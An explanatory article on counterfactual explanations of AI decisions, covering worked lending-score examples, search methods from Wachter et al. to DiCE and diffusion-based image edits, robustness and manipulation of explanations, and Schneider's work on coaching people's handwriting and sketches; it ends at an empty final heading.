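# Explaining AI decisions with changed examples: how it works and whether it helps people

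## What does it mean to explain an AI decision by changing the example?

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have led an automated system to a different decision. For example, a bank that refuses a loan might tell the applicant how much lower their debt would have had to be for approval. The method belongs to explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) reported that there were more than 100 published techniques for computing such explanations. They also cited a review of 117 papers on the subject, only 21% of which included any test with users.

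### A lending rule

Suppose a lender calculates a score of 2 × income − 3 × debt, with both amounts in thousands, and approves a loan if the score is at least 40. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 25 scores 100 − 75 = 25, so the lender refuses. If the applicant had the same income but a debt of 20, the score would be 100 − 60 = 40, and the lender would approve.

The rule is a very small classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a set of categories, here approve and refuse. Income and debt are its features, the properties of the input that the model uses. The combinations of income and debt that score exactly 40 form the decision boundary, where the output switches between approve and refuse. On a chart of income against debt, the boundary is a straight line.

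The version of the applicant with a debt of 20 is a counterfactual example, a changed input that the model puts in a different category from the original. Cutting the debt to 22 raises the score only to 34, so the application is still refused and that version is not a counterfactual example. There is usually more than one counterfactual example. Raising the income to 57.5 and leaving the debt unchanged also brings the score to 40.

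Few real classifiers are simple enough to write out in a line. But anyone who can run a model can change an input and see the result, so the method also works on models whose inner workings nobody can follow. The applicant learns something about the lender's rule, but not necessarily about the world. As Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, the example shows only that this system would have approved the applicant if they had less debt, not that people with less debt repay more reliably.

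### Feature importance and typical cases

The main alternative to this kind of explanation is feature importance, which scores or ranks how much each feature contributed to an output. SHAP, a popular method introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), credits each feature with the change in the model's expected prediction once the feature's value is known. *Interpretabilité des modèles* (2020), a French review of such methods for insurers, shows that for a linear score like the lender's, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the average applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 20 and therefore a score of 60, then income contributes 2 × (50 − 60) = −20 and debt contributes −3 × (25 − 20) = −15. Together they make −35, the gap between this applicant's score of 25 and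 the average of 60.

The importance scores fully account for the applicant's score, but they are a poor guide to the decision. An applicant who reads "income −20, debt −15" cannot tell whether improving one of them would be enough or whether it would take both. Here either would be enough, because an average debt would raise the score to 40 and an average income would raise it to 45. If the lender raised the threshold to 55, the applicant would need both, but the importance scores would stay the same because they don't depend on the threshold.

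Fernández-Loría and colleagues make this argument in general form, and add a case where the feature with the highest importance score has no effect on the decision. Take three yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, and a system that acts when A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ is at least 1. The score is 22, and SHAP assigns 10 to A₃ and 6 to each of the other two. But if either A₁ or A₂ is present, the score is high enough without A₃, and if both are absent, A₃ adds nothing. Computing importance for the decision instead of the score gives A₃ zero, but two rules still get identical importance scores if they differ only in whether changing either feature is enough to change the decision or both must change.

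They do not consider this a fault in feature importance, which was designed to explain predictions. An engineer trying to work out why a model's scores are too low may well prefer a method that covers every feature at once. The debt-20 example, by contrast, leaves out income.

A lender could also show typical cases. An earlier applicant with an income of 48 and a debt of 26 scored 18 and was also refused. Seeing that case may persuade the new applicant that the lender is at least consistent, but it doesn't indicate where the boundary between refusal and approval lies. The case of a similar applicant whom the lender approved would give some indication. It serves much the same purpose as a counterfactual example, but it comes from the lender's files instead of being constructed.

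### Two directions of misunderstanding

In the lending case, the applicant misunderstands the decision, perhaps blaming their postcode when 5 thousand less debt would have reversed it. A machine can also misinterpret what a person meant. For example, someone in a hurry writes a 4 with the top nearly closed, and a digit classifier outputs 9. The writer then has little use for an explanation of why it output 9 and would rather know how to write a 4 that it recognises.

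Schneider (2019), in *Human-to-AI Coach*, altered handwritten digits so that a classifier would misinterpret them less often and people could write them with less effort, while keeping each digit close to the original. Schneider (2020), in *Humans learn too*, worked with sketches and musical notes, and criticised AI research for treating human input as a given and improving only the model, although humans can learn too. A changed example here is an improved version of a person's input that keeps the intended meaning and that the model recognises more reliably.

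Counterfactual examples and improved inputs are both made by altering an input while leaving the model unchanged. A counterfactual example must change the model's output. An improved input must stay in its intended category, so an altered 4 must still be a 4, and the aim is to raise the probability that the classifier assigns to 4. One example can be both if the classifier labels the original a 9 and the altered version a 4, because the alteration then also crosses the decision boundary. The two methods differ more sharply in what a person has to learn. A counterfactual example should give people a more accurate belief about the model, whereas an improved input requires them to move their hand differently, despite decades of habit. Schneider warns that people may find the proposed versions unnatural and struggle at first to reproduce them.

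Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 400 papers in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They distinguish aligning AI to humans from aligning humans to AI, which means helping people understand, criticise and adapt to AI systems. Both uses of changed examples align humans to AI, because the person does the learning. Sometimes the model should change instead. If it is simply bad at recognising 4s, its developers should retrain it. Improved inputs make most sense when users cannot change the model, or when the handwriting would be hard for anyone to read.

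### The 2017 proposal

The usual reference for counterfactual explanations of AI decisions is a law article, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). It discusses whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. Much of that debate assumed that explaining a decision meant explaining the algorithm's inner workings. Wachter and her colleagues thought this extremely hard to do in a way a layperson could use, because a modern neural network can have millions of interacting variables. They proposed telling people what change in their circumstances would have led to a different decision, which doesn't require explaining how the model works. In their example, a person denied a loan because their income was £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have been enough.

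The definition takes this form: the system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned score *p′* if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values differ as little as possible from the old ones. Wachter and colleagues call this the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals, but they do not require the closest. Several nearby worlds may help a person more than the single closest one, especially if the closest involves changing something the person cannot change.

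They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. An example can serve one of these aims well and another badly. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from an entrance exam, earlier grades and race. For one black student, the counterfactual was that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white. This is useless as advice but rather good as grounds for a complaint, because it shows that the prediction depended on race.

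Wachter and colleagues make clear that the reverse inference fails. A counterfactual example that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part, because one example shows only some of the things a decision depends on. Similarly, the refused applicant's debt-20 example leaves income unchanged, even though the lender's rule uses income.

Researchers disagree about whether the idea was new in 2017. Wachter and colleagues name Martens and Provost as their nearest predecessors. Martens and Provost's method explained why a classifier had labelled a web page as adult content by finding words whose removal would change the label. Wachter and colleagues regard that method as specific to documents. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, reply that Martens and Provost's 2014 framework was general, though they concede that the original paper did not make this clear.

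### Why this rather than that

The 2017 proposal was an argument about law and feasibility. The argument that counterfactual explanations suit the way people think draws most on *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller found that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the other thing. He calls the event that happened the fact and the event that didn't the foil. Suppose somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

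Contrast also makes explanations shorter. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. A full explanation of why a picture counts as a spider would have to cover all of these features. To explain why it is a spider rather than a beetle, you only need to mention that it has eight legs and a beetle has six.

The applicant wants to know why the lender refused rather than approved. Approval is the foil, the alternative outcome. Miller distinguishes the foil from a counterfactual, which philosophers of causation use to mean an alternative cause. Here, the counterfactual is the debt of 20. With only two possible outcomes, nobody has to guess the foil. A digit classifier has nine foils for every output, and a system that picks the wrong one won't answer the person's question.

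There is decent evidence that people reason like this. Miller describes an eye-tracking experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which participants watched two balls collide, and their eyes traced the path a ball would have taken without the collision. However, Van Bouwel and Weber, also in Miller's survey, argue that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, with no foil in mind.

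This kind of evidence supports the general form of the explanation but doesn't show whether any particular computer-made example will help. In the survey *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the psychologist Byrne (2019) cautions that some counterfactuals aid comprehension more than others, and recommends using the ones people create themselves as a guide. Counterfactuals may also take more thought than causal statements. Warren and colleagues cite eye-tracking work in which people looked at one picture when they heard a causal statement but several when they heard a counterfactual, as if keeping more than one possibility in mind.

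### Measuring understanding

Experimenters can't observe understanding directly, so they measure it indirectly. In the most common test, participants see new inputs and predict what the model will output. For the lending rule, a good test item would be an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15. Someone who concluded from the earlier example that any debt of 20 or less is acceptable would predict approval, but the score is 80 − 45 = 35 and the lender refuses. Experimenters can also ask which features matter, and a person who has seen only the debt example might well leave out income. Questions like these, which have right answers, measure objective understanding. Self-reported understanding is the participant's own rating of how well they understand the model, and many studies collect it along with ratings of satisfaction and trust.

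People's own ratings of how well they understand a system are easy to collect but not reliable on their own. Byrne (2023), in *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes how people think they understand a system very well until they have to explain how it works. Then they notice the gaps and rate their understanding more accurately. Psychologists call this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

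Whether an explanation appears to help can depend on the measure used, even within one experiment. Warren and colleagues review a study of a simulated app for people with diabetes, in which rule-based contrastive explanations helped users identify the decisive feature and made them feel they understood the system better. But these users predicted the system's output no better than people who had received no explanation.

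Warren and colleagues' own experiment shows why a control group without explanations is needed. Their 127 participants worked with a simulated app that classified people as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving, using five features such as body weight and units drunk. Participants predicted the app's output for 40 cases, seeing the right answer after each prediction. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5. Everyone then predicted the output for another 40 cases without feedback or explanations.

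Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time. That is nearly 14 points above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, since half the cases lay on each side of the limit. The explanations account for 4.6 of those points, because the control group, who saw the right answers and a bare statement that John was over the limit, scored 59.0%.

Practice alone also raised some scores. Participants improved between the first 40 cases and the second 40 on questions about gender and about whether the drinker had a full stomach, with no sign that this depended on the explanation they had read. Researchers who tested people only before and after showing them explanations would have attributed the whole improvement to the explanations.

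A control group of this kind cannot show whether the counterfactual form mattered or whether any explanation would have worked as well. To test this, Warren and colleagues had another group read plain causal statements, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. That group scored 61.4%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups' scores.

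## How does a system find or generate the changed examples?

Wachter and colleagues treat the search for a counterfactual example as a minimisation problem. Their method looks for the changed input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input x′, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The squared term penalizes outputs that differ from y′, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily that penalty counts relative to the distance.

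### Solving the lending case

The refused applicant, with an income of 50 and a debt of 25, is 15 points short of the 40 needed for approval. An extra 7.5 of income or 5 less of debt would close the gap, and so would many combinations of smaller changes to both. Which option is closest to the applicant's current figures depends on how the lender measures distance.

One option is to measure the change as the straight-line distance on a chart of income against debt. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so income and debt change in the ratio of their weights, 2 to 3. Raising income by 2t and cutting debt by 3t adds 4t + 9t = 13t points. The 15 points needed therefore give t = 15/13. Income rises by about 2.3 and debt falls by about 3.5, a distance of about 4.2.

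Another option is to add up the absolute changes. The mixed answer then has a distance of 2.3 + 3.5 = 5.8, while cutting debt alone has a distance of only 5. A change of one thousand adds the same distance whether the applicant makes it to income or debt, but it gains more points on debt, so the closest example changes only debt. Summed absolute changes therefore tend to give sparse examples, which alter few features. Straight-line distance squares each change, so the first small change to any feature adds very little distance, which spreads the change across features.

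If the penalty for missing the target is too small, the distance saved by stopping short outweighs it. With summed absolute changes and λ = 0.1, the minimum falls at a score of about 38.3, and the lender would still refuse. At λ = 1 the score is 39.8. Wachter and colleagues therefore keep raising λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The choice of units also affects which change counts as smallest. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data. If this is 15 for income and 5 for debt, raising income alone is now a change of 7.5/15 = 0.5 and cutting debt alone is a change of 5/5 = 1, so the applicant would be told to earn more instead. Both answers are correct. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that this weighting requires the training data,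 which an outsider who can only query the model doesn't have.

The law school model from the 2017 proposal shows how a poor distance measure can produce unrealistic examples. With unscaled squared changes, the search returned values such as 0.3 for race, which the data records as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues then allowed only 0 or 1, and the search changed grades instead, because grades cover a much narrower range than exam scores and changing them adds little to the distance. One student's grade average went from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. After they scaled the changes by how much each feature varies, the same two students got 2.9 and 3.5.

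### Searching a more complicated model

A neural network's decision boundary can curve and double back, and there is usually no formula for the nearest point on it. The standard approach is gradient descent, which calculates how the sum above would change if each feature moved slightly, moves the features a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats. This can get stuck in a local minimum, where the sum is lower than at nearby points but higher than at some point further away. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

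In practice, "the closest possible world" usually means a fairly close one. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that counterfactual algorithms in general search locally for some nearby input with a different label. Settling for a nearby input is reasonable because even checking whether a counterfactual exists can be hard. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021) proved in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* that this check is NP-complete in their framework, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

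Gradient methods also need access to the model's internals, and some models, such as decision trees, have no useful gradients. Other methods propose candidates, run the model on each and keep those that change its decision. This can take many runs. *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) mentions one image method whose code allows a thousand runs per example by default.

### What counts as a good example

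A changed example must first be valid, meaning that the model actually gives it the claimed output. Proximity is how small the total change is, and sparsity is how few features change. An example is plausible if it resembles cases that actually occur, and feasible (many papers say actionable) if the person could make the changes. A set of examples is diverse if its members differ from one another. A program can score all of these without asking anyone, but people may not prefer the examples that score well.

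The criteria often conflict. In the lending case, the closest example by straight-line distance changes both features and the sparsest changes one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a more awkward case, in which the applicant is 25 and has an income of €25,000. The closest counterfactual example adds ten years to the applicant's age and €40,000 to their income. The sparsest changes only age, but the applicant would have to wait 45 years.

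Proximity conflicts with plausibility because the nearest point across the boundary may lie where there is no data. For example, an applicant with an income of 15 and a debt of 5 scores 15. To reach 40 by changing debt alone, the applicant would need a debt of about −3.3, and a search without limits will return that value. The example is valid under the formula, but nobody has a negative debt. The problem is harder to spot with a neural network, whose output in regions without training data is more or less accidental. An example from such a region describes the model's behavior accurately, but no real applicant will resemble it.

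One remedy is to restrict the search. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) lets users set a permitted range for each feature or list the features that may change. Ranges don't capture how features depend on each other, so the search can still suggest getting a higher degree while becoming younger. The method filters out such combinations afterwards. Another remedy is to use real cases. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) explains a prediction by selecting influential training examples that support or oppose it. These examples may differ from the input in many ways at once, so they don't isolate a change that would be enough to alter the prediction.

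### Several examples, or a region

Running the search from different starting points can produce several examples, but they are often nearly identical. DiCE, a method by Mothilal and colleagues, instead searches for a whole set and rewards it for being spread out. For two examples a distance D apart, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and close to 1 when they are far apart. For larger sets, the reward is the determinant of the matrix of pairwise similarities, 1/(1 + D), which is also close to 0 if any two examples are nearly identical.

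DiCE also replaces the squared penalty with one that drops to zero once the example is past the decision threshold by some margin. If the output is a probability and the target is 1, a squared penalty keeps pushing the example long after it has crossed the threshold of 0.5, which makes the suggested change larger than it needs to be. To reduce the number of changed features, a final step restores them to their original values one by one for as long as the decision stays flipped.

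On four datasets about income, credit and bail, almost all of DiCE's examples were valid and distinct, even in sets of ten. Random restarts did much worse on the bail data, where most of the ten examples were duplicates or invalid. But DiCE's examples lay further from the original, which is hard to avoid because examples that differ widely from each other can't all be close to it.

DiCE has to run a new search for every applicant. *DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a generative model, which produces new data resembling its training data. The model learns from pairs that match each case with similar cases the classifier put in the other category. Once trained, it produces many examples in a single pass. Without retraining it, users can protect certain features or ask for examples that change fewer features. The protection is only a strong preference,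 so the model may still change a protected feature.

All of these are point counterfactuals, with one exact value for each feature. They tend to sit on the boundary, so an applicant who is told to reduce their debt to 20 but only gets it down to 20.1 is refused again. A region counterfactual gives a range of values. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a salary between $50,000 and $54,200. Its method looks for the closest point that has a box of a chosen size around it in which every input gets the desired outcome.

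It does this by alternating between two steps. Suppose the lender wants a box that extends 1 thousand either way in both features. The method starts from the point counterfactual, a debt of 20, and finds the worst input in the box around it, an income of 49 and a debt of 21, which scores 35. It then finds the closest point that would still score at least 40 after the same shift, a debt of about 18.3, which scores 45. The worst input in the new box scores exactly 40, so the method stops. The applicant can now aim for any income from 49 to 51 and any debt from about 17.3 to 19.3, but has to cut more debt than the point counterfactual required.

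### Why images need a generative model

The same search fails on images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. If a classifier's score is even roughly linear in them, changing every number slightly in the direction that raises the score can add up to a large change in the score. The smallest change that flips the label is therefore often invisible. Researchers call images changed in this way adversarial examples and mostly study them as a way to attack classifiers. As Wachter and colleagues observe, an adversarial example is also a counterfactual example. It is valid and extremely close to the original, but it is useless as an explanation because people can't see what changed.

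Pixel differences are a poor measure of how different two images look to a person. Two photographs of one face, smiling and not smiling, differ in thousands of pixels, but a person sees the difference as small. Image methods therefore measure and make changes in the internal representation of a generative model, a list of numbers that the model can turn into an image. Nearby lists tend to give images that look alike, and most of those images look real.

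The mathematics is simplest with an invertible neural network, which turns an image into a list of features z and can turn any such list back into exactly one image. Suppose the classifier's score is w·z + b, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. A positive score means "smiling". Now add a multiple α of the weights to the features and run the network backwards:

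changed image = inverse of (z + αw)

The new score is w·(z + αw) + b = (w·z + b) + α(w·w), so the score changes by α(w·w). If an image scores −6 and w·w is 3, then α = 2 puts it on the boundary and α = 4 gives it a score of +6. This requires no search. It is the same straight-line calculation as in the lending case, where the weights are 2 and −3, w·w is 13 and α is 15/13, except that the step changes the network's features rather than the pixels directly.

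Hvilshøj and colleagues use a variant in which the step runs from the average representation of one class to that of another. Averaging over many images should cancel out features unrelated to the class, such as the background. They make two images for each input, one on the boundary and one well past it. When a cat becomes a dog, the image on the boundary has ears partway between a cat's and a dog's, while the image past it has clear dog ears but may exaggerate the change. The drawback is that the classifier itself has to be an invertible network, and such networks face a trade-off between classification performance and image quality.

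### From GANs to diffusion models

For an ordinary classifier, the generative model has to be separate. Early methods used variational autoencoders, which compress an image to a short list of numbers and reconstruct it, or generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn such a list into an image that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. These methods search for a small change to the list that changes the classifier's decision. Both approaches lose detail, because autoencoders blur images and a GAN has no built-in way to find the list that reproduces a particular photograph.

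Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step. These methods add enough noise to the original that details can change but the overall picture survives. They then remove the noise, using the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards the target class. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME introduced this approach. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on partly noisy images, so some methods estimate the clean image and give the classifier that instead, but errors in the estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable.

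The gradients can also lead back to adversarial examples. To prevent this, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, keep the nudges close to those from a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. This improves the images, but they then depend partly on the second classifier as well as the one being explained.

Later methods restrict where the image may change. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to choose the editable region and updates it as the image develops. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also handles cases where the classifier's nudge points partly against the generator's direction. It splits the nudge into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, and shrinks only the part that opposes the generator.

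Zeng and colleagues compared methods for adding or removing a smile, using a standard measure of how far a set of generated images differs from real ones, where lower is better. The scores were 107 for DiVE (which uses an autoencoder), 21.9 for STEEX (which uses a GAN), 18.1 for DiME, 2.5 for MaskDiME and 2.2 for CLEAR. CLEAR changed the classifier's output for 99.6% of the images and ran 58 times as fast as DiME. So realism and validity are close to solved, at least for small photographs of faces.

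These figures don't measure whether the image reveals everything the classifier relies on. For smiles, CLEAR starts from the 5% of pixels that matter most for the target class, takes the largest connected patch, adds a margin, and copies everything else from the original. So an unchanged background isn't evidence that the classifier ignores it.

In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build the classifier into the diffusion model instead. The classifier works through concepts that people can name, and users switch these on or off to see what changes. This avoids the trouble with noisy images, but the examples explain the built-in classifier rather than one already in use.

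### Editing text

Text consists of separate words, which can't be changed by the small amounts that gradient methods require. Instead, a generator usually proposes edited versions of the text, and the classifier being explained runs on each one. Hvilshøj and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes GPT-2, an early language model, to write sentences similar to the original.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "It was slow but I enjoyed it" as positive. The generator might produce "It was slow but I finished it" and "It was slow but I endured it". If the classifier labels only the second one negative, that is the counterfactual example. If several versions change the label, the method can pick the one with the fewest altered words.

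The generator keeps the sentences fluent, but only re-running the classifier shows whether an edit changes the label. The classifier may still label a sentence positive when any reader would call it negative. The search also covers only the edits the generator proposes, so if it never swaps a director's name, the search will miss any effect the name has on the label. Language models that edit text to explain their own decisions also need their edits checked by a re-run, and a later section covers them.

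### Many valid answers

One decision has many valid counterfactual examples, and the choice among them can be arbitrary. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 60 or a debt of at most 15. An applicant with an income of 50.1 and a debt of 25 is 9.9 short on income and 10 over on debt, so the nearest example changes income. For an applicant with the same debt and an income of 49.9, the nearest example changes debt. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that people may reasonably consider this difference unfair, and that measuring distance by summing absolute changes makes such differences especially likely.

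A provider can also choose examples dishonestly. Hinns and colleagues studied a provider who hides every example that involves sex, relationship or marital status. They used DiCE with ten random seeds on census data, and asked whether an auditor with the full code could detect this. If the provider claimed to choose the closest example, the auditor could see that closer ones existed. If the provider claimed to choose the sparsest, the auditor found no problem in the first ten cases, but checking the first 100 revealed 8 in which a sparser example existed.

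Cheating is even harder to detect without fixed random seeds. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the runs that avoided sensitive features gave sparser examples on average than the unrestricted runs. The version of DiCE in this test tries random changes and stops at the first valid example, so restricting which features it changes can prevent pointless changes. Hinns and colleagues conclude that standard, reproducible procedures will do more good than trying to catch cheating afterwards. Even with such procedures, a provider can try several in private and disclose only the most flattering one.

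### Examples that stop working

An applicant may need a year to pay off the debt, and the lender may retrain its model in that time. A region counterfactual offers limited protection against retraining. The box around a debt of 18.3 allows the applicant to miss by 1 thousand in either feature, but if retraining changes the weight on debt from 3 to 3.3, even the centre of the box scores only 39.5. Maragno and colleagues prove more generally that tolerance to a person's errors doesn't imply tolerance to changes in the model.

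Many methods aim for examples that still work after the model is retrained. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), for instance, looks for examples that a group of models would accept, with one setting for how strongly the models must agree on average. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) found that the published results can't be compared, because each research team chose which model changes to test its method on. They tested eight methods on the same eight kinds of change.

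How often the examples stayed valid depended heavily on how the model changed. On a breast cancer dataset, a method with a probabilistic guarantee against small shifts in the model's parameters kept 94% of its examples valid after such shifts, but only 11% after retraining from a different random start. The guarantee held, but it covered the mildest kind of change. Those shifts altered about 1% of the model's predictions, while retraining on resampled data altered nearly 5%. The most robust method, RobX, moves examples towards stable training cases, and the share that stayed valid never fell below 99.4%. In its strictest setting, it also required people to make the largest changes.

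### Models built to mislead

A model's owner can go further and train the model so that the search gives misleading answers. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) relied on gradient searches getting stuck in local minima. They trained models in which a search from a person's real data ends at a distant example, while a search from very slightly altered data ends at a near one. An auditor who compares two groups using their real data finds that both need equally large changes. The owner can then quietly alter the data of people in the favoured group and offer them an easier route to a favourable decision. In one case, the alteration added half a year to a man's age.

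On data about crime in US communities, the average size of the change needed for a better outcome was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. With the alteration, the average for the others fell to 1.8. The model's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an unmanipulated model, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

Slack and colleagues tried three defences. Adding random noise to the starting point of the search reduced the advantage from about twentyfold to 1.2-fold, but the model's accuracy fell to 75%. Searching over fewer features also helped. Using a model with a quarter of the parameters helped too, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

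A better defence is to find the true nearest example, as Maragno and colleagues' algorithm does for tree-based models and some neural networks. The trick then can't work, because if two inputs are half a unit apart, their distances to the nearest counterfactual example can differ by at most half a unit, whatever the model. But the computing time grows quickly with the size of the model.

Exact search doesn't help if someone has shifted the model's decision boundary. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) reports that adding a small share of malicious records to the training data was nearly always enough to make better outcomes significantly harder to reach, and leaves defences to future research. Cryptography can stop a provider from swapping in a different model or explanation procedure. *ExpProof* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to explanations of confidential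 models. These proofs show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret parts, but a model trained to mislead the agreed procedure would still pass.

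## Can changed examples teach people to give a machine clearer input?

If a machine keeps reading someone's handwritten 4 as a 9, that person needs to see a better 4, preferably one close to their own handwriting. Schneider's two papers describe different ways to make such examples. *Human-to-AI Coach* presents a method that redraws a whole digit at once. *Humans learn too* presents one that edits a sketch stroke by stroke, and also reports an experiment with people.

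### Redrawing a digit

Schneider built the digit coach from an autoencoder, which receives the image and the label of the digit the writer intended. It has no collection of bad 4s paired with ideal corrections to imitate, so it learns by making a weighted sum of four terms as small as possible:

total = a × change + b × misrecognition + c × ink + d × artificiality

The change term adds up the difference in brightness between each pixel of the original and the same pixel of the proposal. It keeps the proposal close to the original digit, so the writer has less to relearn. Schneider adds up plain differences instead of squared ones because altering a stroke can turn pixels from black to white, and squaring would penalise such large changes heavily.

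The misrecognition term is the classifier's error on the proposal, measured against the intended digit. The digits are white on black, so the ink term adds up the brightness of the whole proposal as a rough measure of the effort of writing it. The artificiality term comes from a second network, as in a GAN, and is high when a proposal looks generated. Without this term, the coach might produce marks that suit this one classifier but that people can't read.

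Schneider tested the coach on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier recognised 96.0% of the original test digits. The table shows what happened when Schneider added one term at a time to the change term, which always had a weight of 32. Change and ink are in thousandths of the paper's units.

| Added term and its weight | Digits recognised | Change | Ink |
|---|---|---|---|
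| None | 96.1% | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Misrecognition, 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Misrecognition, 0.24 | 100% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Ink, 16 | 94.6% | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Ink, 32 | 11.4% | 0.98 | under 0.01 |
| Artificiality, 0.64 | 93.2% | 0.32 | 0.96 |

Better recognition required larger changes, and the digits that changed most tended to look worst. The misrecognition term made many digits easier to read but blurred them, and it left one 4 that a person could easily mistake for a 9. A digit that the classifier recognizes better may therefore not look better to a person.

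Using less ink worked up to a point and then failed completely, because of how the formula weighs ink against change. Erasing one unit of ink adds 32 to the penalty for change and subtracts c from the penalty for ink. At c = 16, erasing adds twice as much as it subtracts. At c = 32 the two cancel out, so the total penalty for a blank image is no higher than for a perfect copy of the original, and lower than for a copy with any ink in the wrong place. The coach then returns blank images. The classifier gets 11% of them right, which is about what it would score by giving the same answer every time.

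Combining all four terms gave the best-looking digits, partly because the artificiality term makes pixels brighter and the ink term makes them darker. But someone has to choose how much weight each term gets, and Schneider set the weights by hand.

The recognition rates above 99.9% measure only how well a network can draw digits for a classifier. The coach receives the correct label even for the test digits, so, as Schneider acknowledges, it could ignore the handwriting and return the same textbook 4 for every handwritten 4. Supplying the label is reasonable in a coach, since writers know which digit they meant. But nobody tried to copy the proposals, so the paper has no evidence on whether people's own handwriting would improve.

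### Editing a sketch stroke by stroke

In *Humans learn too*, Schneider represents a drawing as a sequence of points, with markers for where the pen lifts, because a picture of a better digit doesn't show the writer where to start or which way to move the pen. The system can delete part of a stroke, reverse a stroke's direction, change the order of the strokes or move individual points. It then shows the result with numbered strokes and arrows.

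The user chooses whether to aim for better recognition or less drawing time, and how much the sketch may change. The system then tries up to 20,000 small edits. It keeps an edit if the sketch stays within the permitted change, the classifier recognises it correctly, and it scores better on the chosen aim than the best version so far. If the classifier misclassified the original, the system requires correct recognition only after it finds a version that the classifier recognises correctly.

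Suppose a sketch of an angel contains 400 units of visible line and the user allows a 20% change, or 80 units. The system removes 30 units from the end of a wing. The classifier still outputs "angel", with a smaller error than before, so the system keeps this version as the best so far. Next it tries removing a 60-unit halo. That would bring the total change to 90 units, so the system rejects the edit, even if the classifier would do better without the halo.

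The order in which the system tries deletions affects how natural the sketch looks. When it removed strokes in the order people had drawn them, or in reverse, some sketches of angels ended up without heads. The results looked more natural when it deleted only from the ends of strokes, starting with the parts that mattered least to the classifier. Points can move by any small amount, so the system moves them using gradient descent, as many counterfactual methods do, to minimize a weighted sum of the classifier's error, the distance the hand travels and how far the points have moved.

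Most of the results come from QuickDraw, a collection of sketches that people made mainly with a mouse or touchscreen. The classifier recognised 89.7% of the original sketches. Reversing and reordering strokes raised this to 96.1% without changing how the finished drawings looked. The order matters because the classifier processes the points in sequence, so the same drawing made in a different order is a different input. A person who learned the new order would be adapting to this particular classifier, because one that used only the finished picture would treat both versions alike.

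People can't reproduce a stroke exactly, so Schneider also shifted every point at random by up to 10 units in each direction on a canvas 255 units wide. For sketches optimised for recognition through deletion, reversal and reordering, the shifts barely changed the classifier's recognition rate, which went from 98.0% to 97.9%. Sketches optimised for less effort required 29% less hand movement than the originals, but the shifts lowered their recognition rate from 95.8% to 91.1%, because fewer lines leave less room for error.

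### What happened when people copied the sketches

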